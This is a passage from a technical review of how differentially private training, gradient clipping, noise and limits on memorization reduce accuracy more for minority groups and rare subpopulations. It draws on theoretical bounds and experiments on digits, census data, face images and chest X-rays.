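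The difference in brackets is the part of the training signal that clipping removes. A group's loss rises if this part points in the same direction as the group's own gradient, because it would have helped lower that loss.

In the example with 90 zeros and ten tens, the average gradient is 0 when θ is 1.0. Clipping changes it to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the unclipped average minus the clipped one is −0.8. The formula multiplies this difference by each group's gradient, which gives −9 × −0.8 = 7.2 for the minority and 1 × −0.8 = −0.8 for the majority. With a learning rate of 0.01, clipping in one step raises the minority's average loss by 0.072 and lowers the majority's by 0.008.

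Noise works through curvature:

added loss from noise ≈ ½ × learning rate² × noise variance × total curvature

Total curvature is the sum of the second derivatives of the group's loss, one for each weight. The group gradient does not appear because noise is equally likely to push the weights in either direction, so the noise's effect through the gradient averages out. Pruning moves the weights in one direction, so its effect also depends on the gradient.

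For a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, Tran and colleagues also worked out which records have long gradients and high curvature. The gradient's length is proportional to the length of the input, meaning the list of feature values. When developers have rescaled each feature to have an average of zero, unusual people have the longest inputs. Total curvature is proportional to the squared length of the input times a measure of doubt:

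1 − (sum of the squared predicted probabilities)

With two labels, this quantity is twice the p(1 − p) from the pruning analysis, so it is largest for examples near the decision boundary. Clipping and noise should therefore both reduce accuracy more on unusual records, and noise should also reduce it more on records near the boundary.

The researchers tested these ideas on eight tables of data, including records of bank customers, wines and stroke patients. Groups with longer gradients tended to lose more from clipping, and those with longer inputs tended to lose more overall. In a simpler private method, which trains a model normally and then adds noise to its final weights, groups with higher total curvature lost more, as the theory predicts.

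When the researchers varied the relative sizes of two groups in three of the datasets, neither the groups' gradient norms nor their losses changed noticeably. Differences between the tasks may explain why the results for rare digits seem to conflict with this finding. A network needs some weights specifically to recognize an "8", and only images of "8" train those weights. The same pattern may predict income equally well for several ethnic groups, in which case the majority's records also train the weights used for the minority.

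Tran and colleagues' proof that clipping harms one group more than another applies only in limited cases. It assumes two groups and a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks do not have convex losses. For a minority with 10% of the data, the theorem also requires the minority's gradient to be longer than about 26 times the clipping limit plus 24 times the majority's gradient. In the example with tens and zeros, that threshold is 50 and the minority's gradient is only 9, so the theorem does not apply, even though clipping clearly harms the minority more.

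### A changed direction or a shorter step

Esipova and colleagues argued that this analysis misses the main problem because it considers the lengths of gradients but not their directions. Clipping leaves the direction of each example's gradient unchanged, but it can change the direction of the sum.

Suppose each of 90 majority examples has the gradient (1, 0) and each of 10 minority examples has the gradient (0, 9). The sum is (90, 90), so a training step adjusts both weights equally. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 changes the sum to (90, 10), so the step adjusts the second weight only one-ninth as much as the first. If a developer instead divided every gradient by nine, the sum would be (10, 10). The step would be shorter but keep its original direction, and a higher learning rate could restore its length.

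A wrong direction is harder to correct because the same groups lose influence at every step and the errors build up. In the example with tens and zeros, ordinary training at θ = 0.5 moves the estimate up towards 1.0, while training with clipping moves it down towards 0.11. A higher learning rate would only make the clipped estimate approach 0.11 sooner.

To compare the two kinds of error, the researchers trained networks on the digits without adding noise. One network took steps in the original direction but with the length of the clipped gradient. The other took steps in the clipped direction but with the original length.

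| Error in each step | Accuracy on "2" | Accuracy on "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Wrong direction | 96.8% | 84.1% |

Steps in the wrong direction did more damage than steps of the wrong length, especially to the rare digit. But the comparison does not include a network with neither error, so it does not show how much either error reduced accuracy. The ordinary model in the researchers' main experiments was probably trained under different conditions, since it reached only 84.3% on "8", less than the network with steps of the wrong length.

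Esipova and colleagues found that, on the Adult data, the earlier theory did not predict that clipping would harm one group more, while a new bound based on direction closely tracked the difference between the groups. They also found that scaling gradients by a common factor nearly eliminated the error in direction and narrowed the gaps, although it increased the error from noise.

They acknowledge that no definition fully separates the two errors, because the damage from a wrong direction also depends on the step's length. They also cannot explain the finished model by adding up the effects of single steps, because each step changes the starting point for the next.

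Noise can also lower a small group's accuracy, which somewhat qualifies their view that errors from noise tend to cancel out over training. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, noise alone lowered accuracy on the digit "8" by four points, and adding noise to clipping lowered it 16 points more than clipping alone did. The noise does average zero, but a weight that only a few examples correct can still be far from its best value when training stops.

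### Features, clipping and group size in a two-layer network

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) analysed a small convolutional network without assuming a convex loss. In their data model, each input has two patches, one containing a feature that indicates the label and the other containing random background. Each label has a common feature, which most of its examples share, and a rare one, so each group is a combination of a label and a feature.

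They proved an upper bound on each group's loss on new data. One part of the bound shrinks as training continues, and another shrinks as the dataset grows. The part due to privacy noise does neither. It is proportional to:

1 / (group's share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

The feature-to-noise ratio is the strength of the group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The clipping factor is the clipping limit divided by the combined strength of the feature and the background. A smaller clipping factor means clipping removes more of the gradient.

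Xu and Chen conclude that private training can harm one group more than another for three reasons: weaker features, heavier clipping and a smaller share of the data. The first two partly offset each other, because a strong feature stands out from the noise but also produces long gradients. Multiplying the two factors gives:

(clipping limit / noise) × feature strength / (feature strength + background strength)

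Stronger features therefore help overall, but each further increase in strength helps less. If the background has a strength of 4, this product is 2.5 times as large for a feature of strength 4 as for one of strength 1. If the group with the weaker feature also has a ninth as many examples, its privacy term is 22.5 times as large as the other group's.

The theory also explains why longer training may not help a group that the network learns slowly. At a fixed level of privacy, more steps require more noise at each step, and the privacy term grows with the square root of the number of steps.

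Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound on the expected loss. Its privacy term grows when a group's share of the data or its feature-to-noise ratio falls, although another term weakens the bound unless the dataset is large. They assumed that different groups' features have nothing in common, so a minority gains nothing from the majority's examples. The theory probably overstates the harm when groups share useful features.

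The experiments support parts of the theory. With artificial data, losses generally rose as noise increased, and the gaps between groups widened. But the largest group also had the strongest feature and the smallest group the weakest, so the test could not fully separate the effects of group size and feature strength. With real digits, the researchers weakened the feature by shrinking each digit and surrounding it with blank space. The accuracy of private training fell from 97% to 86% with the most padding.

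They also varied the number of training images of "5" while keeping 3,000 of every other digit, at an ε of 3. The private models' accuracy on "5" was 97% with 3,000 images, 96% with 1,000, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. They reported no results for a non-private model in either digit experiment, so these figures do not show how much of the decline DP-SGD caused.

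## Rare cases and the cost of limiting memorization

Some rare cases have only one training example, so any technique that stops a model from memorizing single examples should make it less accurate on those cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built a theory on this idea and applied it to both private training and compression. This explanation for lost accuracy is more general than one based on clipping and noise, which belong to one method of private training.

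### Why a model should memorize examples it sees once

Feldman treats data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these combinations are common, and many are rare. Feldman's calculations use the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on.

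Suppose a training set of 50,000 bird photographs contains one heron in fog. Such pictures might make up one in 50,000 of all bird photographs, in which case learning from this one will help with about one new photograph in 50,000. Or the picture might be so unusual that nothing like it will appear again, and learning it is useless. A single photograph isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Since a long-tailed dataset contains thousands of such pictures, and many of them do have counterparts in new data, the best strategy is to memorize them all, including the useless ones.

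Feldman calculated what it costs to ignore singletons, the examples that are alone in representing their subpopulation. Let α be a subpopulation's frequency and n the number of training examples. The expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once is:

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

E stands for an average over all subpopulations. The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance of appearing exactly once, so subpopulations that are likely to do so get more weight. Feldman then proved that:

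expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and singletons make up about 17% of the training set. If there are ten equally common classes, a model that merely guesses the singletons' labels has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of 15%.

The argument holds only if enough subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n. If every subpopulation were either common or extremely rare, ignoring singletons would barely reduce accuracy. The model must also be unable to work out a singleton's label from the other examples, and learning that label must improve its predictions for the rest of the subpopulation. Feldman proved that this improvement occurs in certain linear classifiers and expects it in neural networks too.

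### The definition of memorization

Feldman defines how far a training method memorizes an example's label as follows:

memorization = P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

As in the definition of privacy, the probabilities come from random choices during training. Suppose 95% of the networks trained on an odd picture of a bee label it correctly, but only 15% of those trained without it do. The picture's memorization is the difference, 0.80. For a typical picture of a bee, both figures might be close to 99%, so its memorization is close to zero even when a network fits it perfectly.

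Average memorization over the training set almost exactly equals the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. For example, a network that gets 100% of its training images right and 76% of new ones has an average memorization of about 0.24.

### How privacy and compression limit it

The definition of differential privacy limits memorization. Its guarantee covers any set of models, including those that label a given example correctly. If a model trained without the example labels it correctly with probability p, training on the example can raise that probability to at most e^ε p + δ. Memorization is the increase in this probability, and since p cannot exceed 1, it is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. For example, if ten labels are equally likely, a model trained without a singleton guesses its label correctly 10% of the time. With an ε of 1.8 and a negligible δ, training on the singleton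 can raise this to at most about 60%.

The cap on memorization loosens quickly as ε grows. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proved a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), but even that limit is 0.46 at an ε of 1 and 0.98 at 4.67, the value in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's species experiment. At 4.67, the guarantee allows almost complete memorization, so if a private model still fails to memorize rare examples, the reason must be the way DP-SGD works and not the guarantee.

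The link to compression is looser. Feldman argues that compression and similar techniques in effect penalize a model for using capacity. Fitting a label that the other examples do not predict usually takes extra capacity, so the model will not fit it if the penalty exceeds the benefit. Feldman calls this picture somewhat simplistic, and it provides no formula for calculating how much a sparsity of 90% limits memorization. A network with 25 million weights still has 2.5 million after 90% are pruned, which may be plenty to memorize the rare cases among 50,000 images.

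### What a cap of one half would cost

Feldman calculated how much accuracy a model loses when memorization is limited to 0.5 and there are ten equally likely classes. Under this cap, a model can correctly label at most 60% of cases from a singleton's subpopulation, 10% by guessing and another 50% through memorization. A model without the cap can label them all correctly, so the cap lowers accuracy by 40 points on new cases from subpopulations that appear once in training. The fourth column of the table follows from Feldman's formula, and the added error is 40% of the value in that column.

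| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | New cases from subpopulations that appear once | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 8.8% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 7.8% | 3.1 points |

These are minimum costs, because they leave out subpopulations with two or three examples, which a cap can also affect.

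If a dataset contains 50,000 examples from a large group and 10,000 from a small one, and each group has its own 5,000 subpopulations, the large group loses 1.5 points of accuracy and the small group loses 3.5. A group can also lose more because it is more varied. If two groups supply 50,000 examples each, but one has 25,000 subpopulations and the other 5,000, the more varied group loses twice as much.

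The comparison reverses if the increase in error is measured proportionally. The cap raises the large group's error from 1.8% to 3.3%, an increase of over 80%, and the small group's from 11.3% to 14.8%, an increase of 31%. The theory therefore predicts that the small group will lose more percentage points of accuracy, but not that its error will increase by a larger proportion.

### Memorization in real image networks

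Measuring memorization directly would require leaving out each training image in turn and retraining many times, which takes millions of training runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, giving every network a random 70% of the training images. For each training image, they then compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They used the same networks to estimate each training image's influence on each test image, meaning how much more often a network got the test image right if it had trained on the training image.

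About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Many of the most memorized images were ambiguous or mislabeled, while others were correctly labeled but unusual, which matches the mixture of useless and useful examples that the theory predicts.

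If the theory is right, a memorized image should mainly help with a few test images that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended heavily on only one training image.

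They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Part of the benefit comes from how people assembled the dataset, because the pairs with the strongest influence were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But these pairs were fewer than a fifth of the total, and most of the others contained similar-looking pictures from different sources.

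The experiments support the claim that memorizing rare examples helps with similar new ones. Feldman and Zhang infer that limiting memorization will hurt under-represented subpopulations most, but they did not test private training or compression.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained an image transformer on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, with and without a penalty that stops memorization. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. But a class with 70 images is far from a singleton, so either most images in these classes belonged to rare subpopulations, or the penalty also blocked some ordinary learning.

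Limiting memorization could also do harm beyond rare subpopulations. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples help a model handle new combinations of features.

### DP-SGD and unusual images

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, studied whether DP-SGD suppresses memorization in practice. Like Xu and Chen, they analysed a two-layer network whose inputs have two patches, one for the class's signal and one for the background. In their version, the background also has a structure typical of the class. The network memorizes an example when one of its filters, a small set of weights, comes to match that example's background.

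They proved that this match builds up over many training steps, that clipping slows the build-up and that privacy noise disrupts it. A trained network can classify a new input either by a strong signal or by a background that resembles what it has memorized. Relying on the background is more fragile because the noise that interferes with it grows with the square root of the number of values in a patch. In ordinary training, a more distinctive background can make an input easier to classify, but with enough privacy noise this advantage disappears from the upper bound on the error rate. They conclude that unusual inputs suffer more, but they compare only upper bounds on two error rates, which does not prove that the actual rates differ.

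Their experiments used an ε of 8, at which the guarantee itself allows almost any amount of memorization. On artificial data, ordinary training matched signals and backgrounds about equally well, but under DP-SGD the match with backgrounds was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues also ranked test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much each added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least unusual images, while private networks were clearly less accurate on the most unusual.

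This supports the theory but does not show that lost memorization is the cause. Tran and colleagues' analysis of clipping also predicts larger losses for unusual inputs, at least in simple classifiers, because those inputs tend to have larger gradients.

### When a private and accurate model must fail a minority

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, asked whether any private method could avoid harming minorities. In their model, the majority group consists of a few common subpopulations and the minority group of N rare ones, which together make up a share p of the data. The number of training examples, m, grows with N so that N/m approaches a constant c. They measure unfairness as the minority group's error minus the overall error.

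Their Theorem 1 has these conditions:

- The method is private with an ε below 1.11 and a δ below 0.01.
- The model makes no mistakes on subpopulations that appear more than once in training.
- For each minority subpopulation, no label has more than a 10% chance of being the right one before training.

For any target below 2.5%, there are then values of p and c that keep the overall error within the target but leave the minority's error at least 50 percentage points above the overall error.

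The proof depends on how often each subpopulation appears in the training data. In a large enough dataset, every common subpopulation appears many times, so the model gets it right. The errors fall on minority subpopulations that appear once or never. Differential privacy limits accuracy on those that appear once, and the model has no examples of the others to learn from. If the minority makes up 2% of the data, even getting all of it wrong adds only 2 percentage points to the overall error.

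Privacy contributes little to the gap between minority and overall error in this proof. The proof sets c to 10, so there are ten minority subpopulations for every training example, and at least 97% of these subpopulations never appear in training. If the labels of different subpopulations are unrelated, a model trained without differential privacy would also be wrong about the missing ones at least 90% of the time, and its minority error would also exceed its overall error by more than 50 percentage points.

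Their Theorem 2 reveals more about privacy. It allows some mistakes on common subpopulations and uses a lemma about rare ones. Suppose that the labels of different subpopulations are independent, and that the likeliest label for any subpopulation has probability q. Any private method is then wrong with a probability above (1 − q)/3 on subpopulations that appear fewer than s times, where s is the smaller of these two numbers, rounded down:

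(ln 2)/ε and ln(1/(2δ))

The lemma holds because changing one label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most about e^ε. Changing every label in a subpopulation of fewer than s examples can therefore at most roughly double that probability, so the model's predictions can depend only weakly on those labels. The guaranteed gap between the minority and everyone else is larger when privacy is stricter, when there are more minority subpopulations relative to the size of the training set, and when labels are harder to guess.

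Theorem 3 describes a way to reduce the gap that also lowers accuracy. If ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, the model starts to fail on common subpopulations as well, so the gap narrows because the majority does worse.

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate these results with a simple private method for two labels. It flips each training label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), then predicts the more common label in each subpopulation. The chance of a wrong prediction works out as follows:

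| Examples of the subpopulation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 27% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% |
| 100 | 31% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 6% | Almost 0% |

### Tests of the theorems and a reply

Sanyal and colleagues trained a network to predict gender from CelebA photographs and used 11 other attributes to sort the photographs into subpopulations. The minority group consisted of all subpopulations with fewer than 40 test images. Stricter privacy widened the gap between this group's accuracy and overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and a table of law students' records, the gap was small at the strictest settings, where the models did badly on all groups. Among models with an overall accuracy above 75–80%, stricter privacy again widened the gap. The CIFAR-10 result is partly due to how the researchers chose the minority images, because they used memorization estimates to do so.

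They then sorted CelebA by a different set of 11 attributes. The new subpopulations had almost the same range of sizes, but private training did not greatly widen the gap for the small ones, so rarity alone does not determine the harm. One possible reason is that some rare combinations of attributes make no difference to the task. If a network can recognize a man's face whether or not he wears a necktie, it does not need to memorize men with neckties separately.

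Kulynych and colleagues replied that the lemma's lower limit on error vanishes for subgroups of more than 100 examples, even at an ε of 0.1. The formula supports this, since the threshold s is at most 6 at that ε. At an ε of 1, s is zero, so the lemma sets no lower limit on error.

The reply does not fully resolve the problem, for two reasons. First, Kulynych and colleagues experimented on recorded groups, such as blond men, but the lemma applies to each subpopulation separately. A group of 1,000 people could consist of 500 subpopulations with two examples each, and the lemma would cover all of them at an ε of 0.1. Second, a private method can do badly even when there is no lower limit on its error. With 100 examples and an ε of 0.1, the label-flipping method is wrong 31% of the time.

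### How far the account explains losses for minority groups

A demographic minority with thousands of training examples is not a singleton, so the long-tail account predicts an extra loss for it only to the extent that a larger share of its members than of the majority's belong to rare subpopulations. This would happen if the group were as varied as the majority but had fewer examples. However, Feldman's calculation assumes that the two groups share no subpopulations, so, like Xu and Chen's theory, it probably overstates the loss when the minority also benefits from the majority's examples. None of these studies counted the rare subpopulations within demographic groups and compared the counts with each group's loss.

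Memorization is also unlikely to explain some of the largest losses. With 500 training images of the digit "8", Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private network was 20 points less accurate on that digit than their ordinary one. Yet Feldman and Zhang, who used the full MNIST training set, found that only 33 of the 10,000 test images depended heavily on a memorized example. More ways of writing an "8" would be rare among only 500 images, but probably not enough to account for 20 points. Clipping and noise are a better explanation, because they can keep a network from learning a small class well even when its examples look alike.

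The evidence from compression is mixed. Pruned networks lost accuracy on rare diseases first, as the account predicts. But Wu and colleagues found that compressed language models retained a larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones. When You and colleagues removed a few channels from a network trained on Waterbirds, accuracy on minority images fell mainly on the training set. In Feldman's terms, much of what the network lost may have been memorized outliers that didn't help it classify new images.

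The memorization account does not cover selective classification. Abstention after training does not change a model's weights, so it does not change what the model has memorized. If abstention widens the gap between groups, the explanation must involve how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in each group.

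## Whether better private training removes the gap

Many early experiments with private training reused settings that suited ordinary training. A badly chosen learning rate or clipping limit makes a private model less accurate overall, and may by itself cause more errors for some groups than for others. Researchers therefore disagree about how much of minority groups' extra accuracy loss comes from privacy itself and how much better training would remove.

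### A rare digit and two census tables

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with the rare digit "8". They also trained a logistic regression, a classifier that gives each input feature one weight, on the census tables Adult and Dutch, and on a version of Dutch sampled to have three men for every woman. Epsilon was 6.55 for the digits and between 2.66 and 3.29 for the tables.

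| Dataset and group | Share of data | Ordinary accuracy | Private accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, "2" | 11% | 99.0% | 92.0% | 7 |
| Digits, "8" | 1% | 92.9% | 24.9% | 68 |
| Adult, men | 68% | 76.1% | 68.7% | 7 |
| Adult, women | 32% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 3 |
| Dutch, men | 50% | 80.1% | 64.8% | 15 |
| Dutch, women | 50% | 77.4% | 72.8% | 5 |
| Dutch resampled, men | 75% | 83.4% | 74.8% | 9 |
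| Dutch resampled, women | 25% | 70.6% | 46.6% | 24 |

On Adult, the majority lost more percentage points of accuracy than the minority, although both groups' errors grew by a factor of about 1.3. On Dutch, men lost more when the groups were equal in size, and women lost more when they made up a quarter of the data.

To explain how a large group can lose more, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied adversarial training) bounded the expected error in each group's gradient during one private step:

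error in group gradient ≤ (noise + total gradient length removed by clipping) / group's examples in the batch

Suppose a batch has 200 examples from a large group, each with a gradient of length 3, and 50 from a small group, each with a gradient of length 0.8. The clipping limit is 1 and the noise has size 10. The bound is (10 + 400)/200 = 2.05 for the large group and 10/50 = 0.2 for the small one, whose gradients are not clipped. The large group has less noise per example because it has more examples, but clipping still removes two-thirds of each of its gradients. Gradients stay long when a model cannot fit a group well, for instance because the group's labels are harder to predict from the available features.

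However, the size of the gradient norm may partly result from poor training. After ordinary training on the Adult dataset, the norm was 0.08 for men and 0.11 for women. After private training, it was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women.

The private models for the census tables also seem to have learned very little. Demelius and colleagues report that about 31% of the men and 12% of the women in Adult earn over $50,000. Predicting a low income for everyone would therefore be 69% accurate for men and 88% for women, almost exactly the private model's scores. On the resampled Dutch data, the private model was less accurate for women than random guessing. These results show which group suffers when private training nearly fails, and it may not be the same group when training works.

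The clipping limit also explains most of the accuracy loss on the digit "8". Raising it from 1 to 5, with proportionally more noise to keep epsilon the same, reduced the loss on "8" from 68 points to 11 and the loss on "2" from 7 points to 1.5, which still left a gap of more than nine points between the two digits.

### Choosing settings for the private model

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, tested whether private models do better with settings chosen for private training. They used five datasets: Adult, two newer US census datasets on income and employment, law students' bar exam results (LSAC), and records of re-arrest (COMPAS). For each dataset, they searched over learning rates, network depths, clipping limits and other settings, once for ordinary training and once for private training. They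 then compared an ordinary model, a private model with the ordinary model's settings, and a private model with the settings chosen for private training.

The researchers compared groups formed by combining race and sex. The gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst groups' scores, averaged over ten runs. They call it a gap in AUC, but the group scores they publish for the employment data equal the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases.

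| Dataset | Ordinary: AUC | Gap | Private, ordinary settings: AUC | Gap | Private, own settings: AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Census income | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Census employment | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| LSAC | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

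With its own settings, the private model recovered most of the lost AUC on every dataset except LSAC. Its gap between groups was smaller than the ordinary model's on three datasets and larger on two. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that private training does not have to make a model less fair, and suggest that clipping and noise may help by reducing overfitting.

The averages conceal changes in both directions. These are the accuracies for some of the groups in the employment data:

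| Group | Training examples | Ordinary | Private, ordinary settings | Private, own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 7,966 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 82.8% |
| Black women | 644 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 81.7% |
| Black men | 625 | 83.7% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| American Indian women | 109 | 76.2% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Native Hawaiian women | 33 | 64.6% | 69.3% | 86.4% |

The smallest groups have the most extreme scores, so they often determine the gap between best and worst, but their scores are unreliable. The published rates for Native Hawaiian women are possible only if the three models were tested on 13, 15 and 22 of them, so the researchers apparently used a different set of people for each model. That difference could easily explain the group's 22-point gain. Larger groups are less affected, because a different sample of several hundred people would change their accuracy by only a few points.

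### Pretraining and averaged weights

Starting with a stronger pretrained network may help more than choosing better training settings. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) started with a network of 72 million weights, pretrained on 14 million public photographs. They then trained it privately on two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, in batches of 4,096 images.

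They also averaged the weights over the course of training. After each step, the new average combined 90% of the old average with 10% of the current weights. Because the noise differs at every step, much of it cancels in the average. Averaging doesn't weaken DP-SGD's privacy guarantee, which already covers every intermediate set of weights.

At an epsilon of 8, the private network's AUC was 0.892 on CheXpert and 0.795 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.900 and 0.811 for the same network trained without privacy. The researchers measured each group's gap as the overall AUC minus the group's AUC. On MIMIC-CXR they compared groups by age, sex, race, type of insurance and some combinations of these, and averaged over 20 runs. On average, the private and ordinary models had nearly the same gaps for both small and large groups, though the difference between the models varied more for small groups. The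 largest gap by age or insurance was smaller in the private models, while the largest gap by race or sex was bigger.

This is the best evidence that private training can avoid a larger drop in performance for demographic minorities. But the privacy guarantee does not cover the photographs used for pretraining, and AUC does not measure how many sick patients in each group a model would miss at a given threshold.

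Berrada and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, where each group is a label class. The private network, at an epsilon of 8, was 81% accurate, compared with 93% for the ordinary one, and had wider accuracy gaps between classes. But when they stopped training the ordinary network early, at about 80% accuracy, its worst class did about as badly as the private network's. They attributed the wider gaps to lower overall accuracy rather than to anything specific to privacy.

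Comparing models of equal accuracy only tests whether privacy distributes errors more unevenly than other causes of error do. It doesn't measure what a developer loses by adding privacy, because the alternative is the 93% model rather than one whose training stopped early. The extra loss on the worst class still affects the people the model serves, whatever its cause.

The researchers also found that a single private run can be misleading. They trained 50 networks at each privacy level, and without weight averaging, accuracy on each class varied widely between runs. In some runs, the network recognized only 45% of cats, although 82% of the images it labeled "cat" were cats. In others, it labeled too many images as cats, at the expense of other classes. Averaging the weights made these results much more stable.

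Even this improved training failed when a class became very rare. With half or a quarter of the usual cat images, private networks did about as well on cats as ordinary networks of similar overall accuracy, at least for part of training. With a tenth, about 500 images, the private network never predicted "cat", even though its overall accuracy was about 75%. The difficulty of a class mattered as well as its size. Cars are easier to recognize, and the private network kept up with ordinary ones on cars when it had a quarter of the usual images, but fell well behind with a tenth.

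The X-ray and CIFAR-10 results are compatible, because the majority's X-rays can help a model diagnose the same diseases in a minority, whereas a CIFAR-10 model learns to recognize cats only from images of cats. Pretraining may also have helped by supplying useful features before private training began, but Berrada and colleagues did not test rare classes with a pretrained network.

### A larger test of tuning

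Demelius and colleagues questioned the claim that tuning solves the problem. They first reanalyzed the results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues. In those results, private training with ordinary settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, Adult and census income. Tuning removed the added gap for census income but not for Adult.

They then ran their own experiments at an epsilon of 5 on six datasets, each with two groups. On Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, the groups were men and women, and the researchers tried all 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length, clipping limit and other settings. They tried 150 random combinations on the other three datasets, which were employment records for people with and without impaired vision, CelebA photographs of people with and without glasses, and digits with few examples of "8". The table gives overall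 accuracy and the accuracy gap between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy | Gap | Private, ordinary settings: accuracy | Gap | Private, own settings: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6% | 11.3 | 84.9% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 11.8 |
| COMPAS | 65.3% | 4.9 | 54.6% | 11.5 | 64.8% | 2.7 |
| Employment | 83.3% | 0.8 | 83.2% | 0.5 | 83.3% | 0.7 |
| CelebA | 96.1% | 5.4 | 93.8% | 9.1 | 94.4% | 9.3 |
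| Digits | 97.8% | 8.8 | 89.8% | 33.4 | 91.9% | 36.3 |

Private training with untuned settings significantly widened the accuracy gap on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and the digits. Tuning brought the gap back to the non-private model's level only on COMPAS. The untuned private model there had been 54.6% accurate, barely above the 52% it would have reached by predicting that nobody would be re-arrested. On CelebA and the digits, tuning raised overall accuracy but did not narrow the gap. On Adult, the remaining effect was about half a percentage point, too small to matter much in practice.

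Results often differed on other metrics. On the employment data, private training did not widen the accuracy gap, but it increased the difference between the groups' predicted employment rates from 38 points to 41. On LSAC, it did not widen the gap in accuracy or AUC, but it did widen the gap in AUC-PR, a related score that measures how many of the cases a model ranks highest are truly positive. Tuning removed the increase in the AUC-PR gap.

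Tuning still had advantages over borrowing settings from ordinary training, which gave unpredictable results. Settings that gave private models similar accuracy also tended to give them similar gaps, so the researchers expect little further benefit from choosing settings for both accuracy and fairness.

These experiments do not contradict the X-ray results, because Demelius and colleagues used small networks without pretraining or weight averaging, and batches of at most 512. Their results show that tuning alone is unreliable, especially for images, but they did not test how much the other improvements would help on the same tasks.

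### Repairs that change each group's influence

Some researchers have changed DP-SGD itself. Xu and colleagues give each group its own clipping limit:

group's limit = base limit × (1 + share of the group's gradients above the base limit / share of all gradients above it)

If 60% of a group's gradients exceed the base limit, compared with 30% of all gradients, the group's limit is three times the base limit. The method adds noise to the counts behind these percentages to keep them private, which uses only about 0.01 of epsilon. It also adds enough noise to the gradients to hide an example from the group with the highest limit. The different limits even out accuracy across groups, but they also give groups with lower limits stronger privacy than the stated epsilon.

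With this change, private training lowered accuracy by 4 points on the digit "8" and 3 on "2". On the resampled Dutch data, the loss was 4 points for women and 3 for men, and on Adult it was 2 for women and 3 for men. A simpler method that gave smaller groups more weight, regardless of their gradients, equalized the losses on the two digits at 15 points each and changed nothing on Adult. Part of the benefit of group-specific limits may come from less severe clipping overall. On the digits, a single clipping limit of 5 reduced overall accuracy slightly less than group-specific limits did, but left a much wider gap. The researchers did not report this comparison for the census tables.

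Group-specific clipping requires a group label for every training example. Developers may not have such labels, or may not be allowed to use them.

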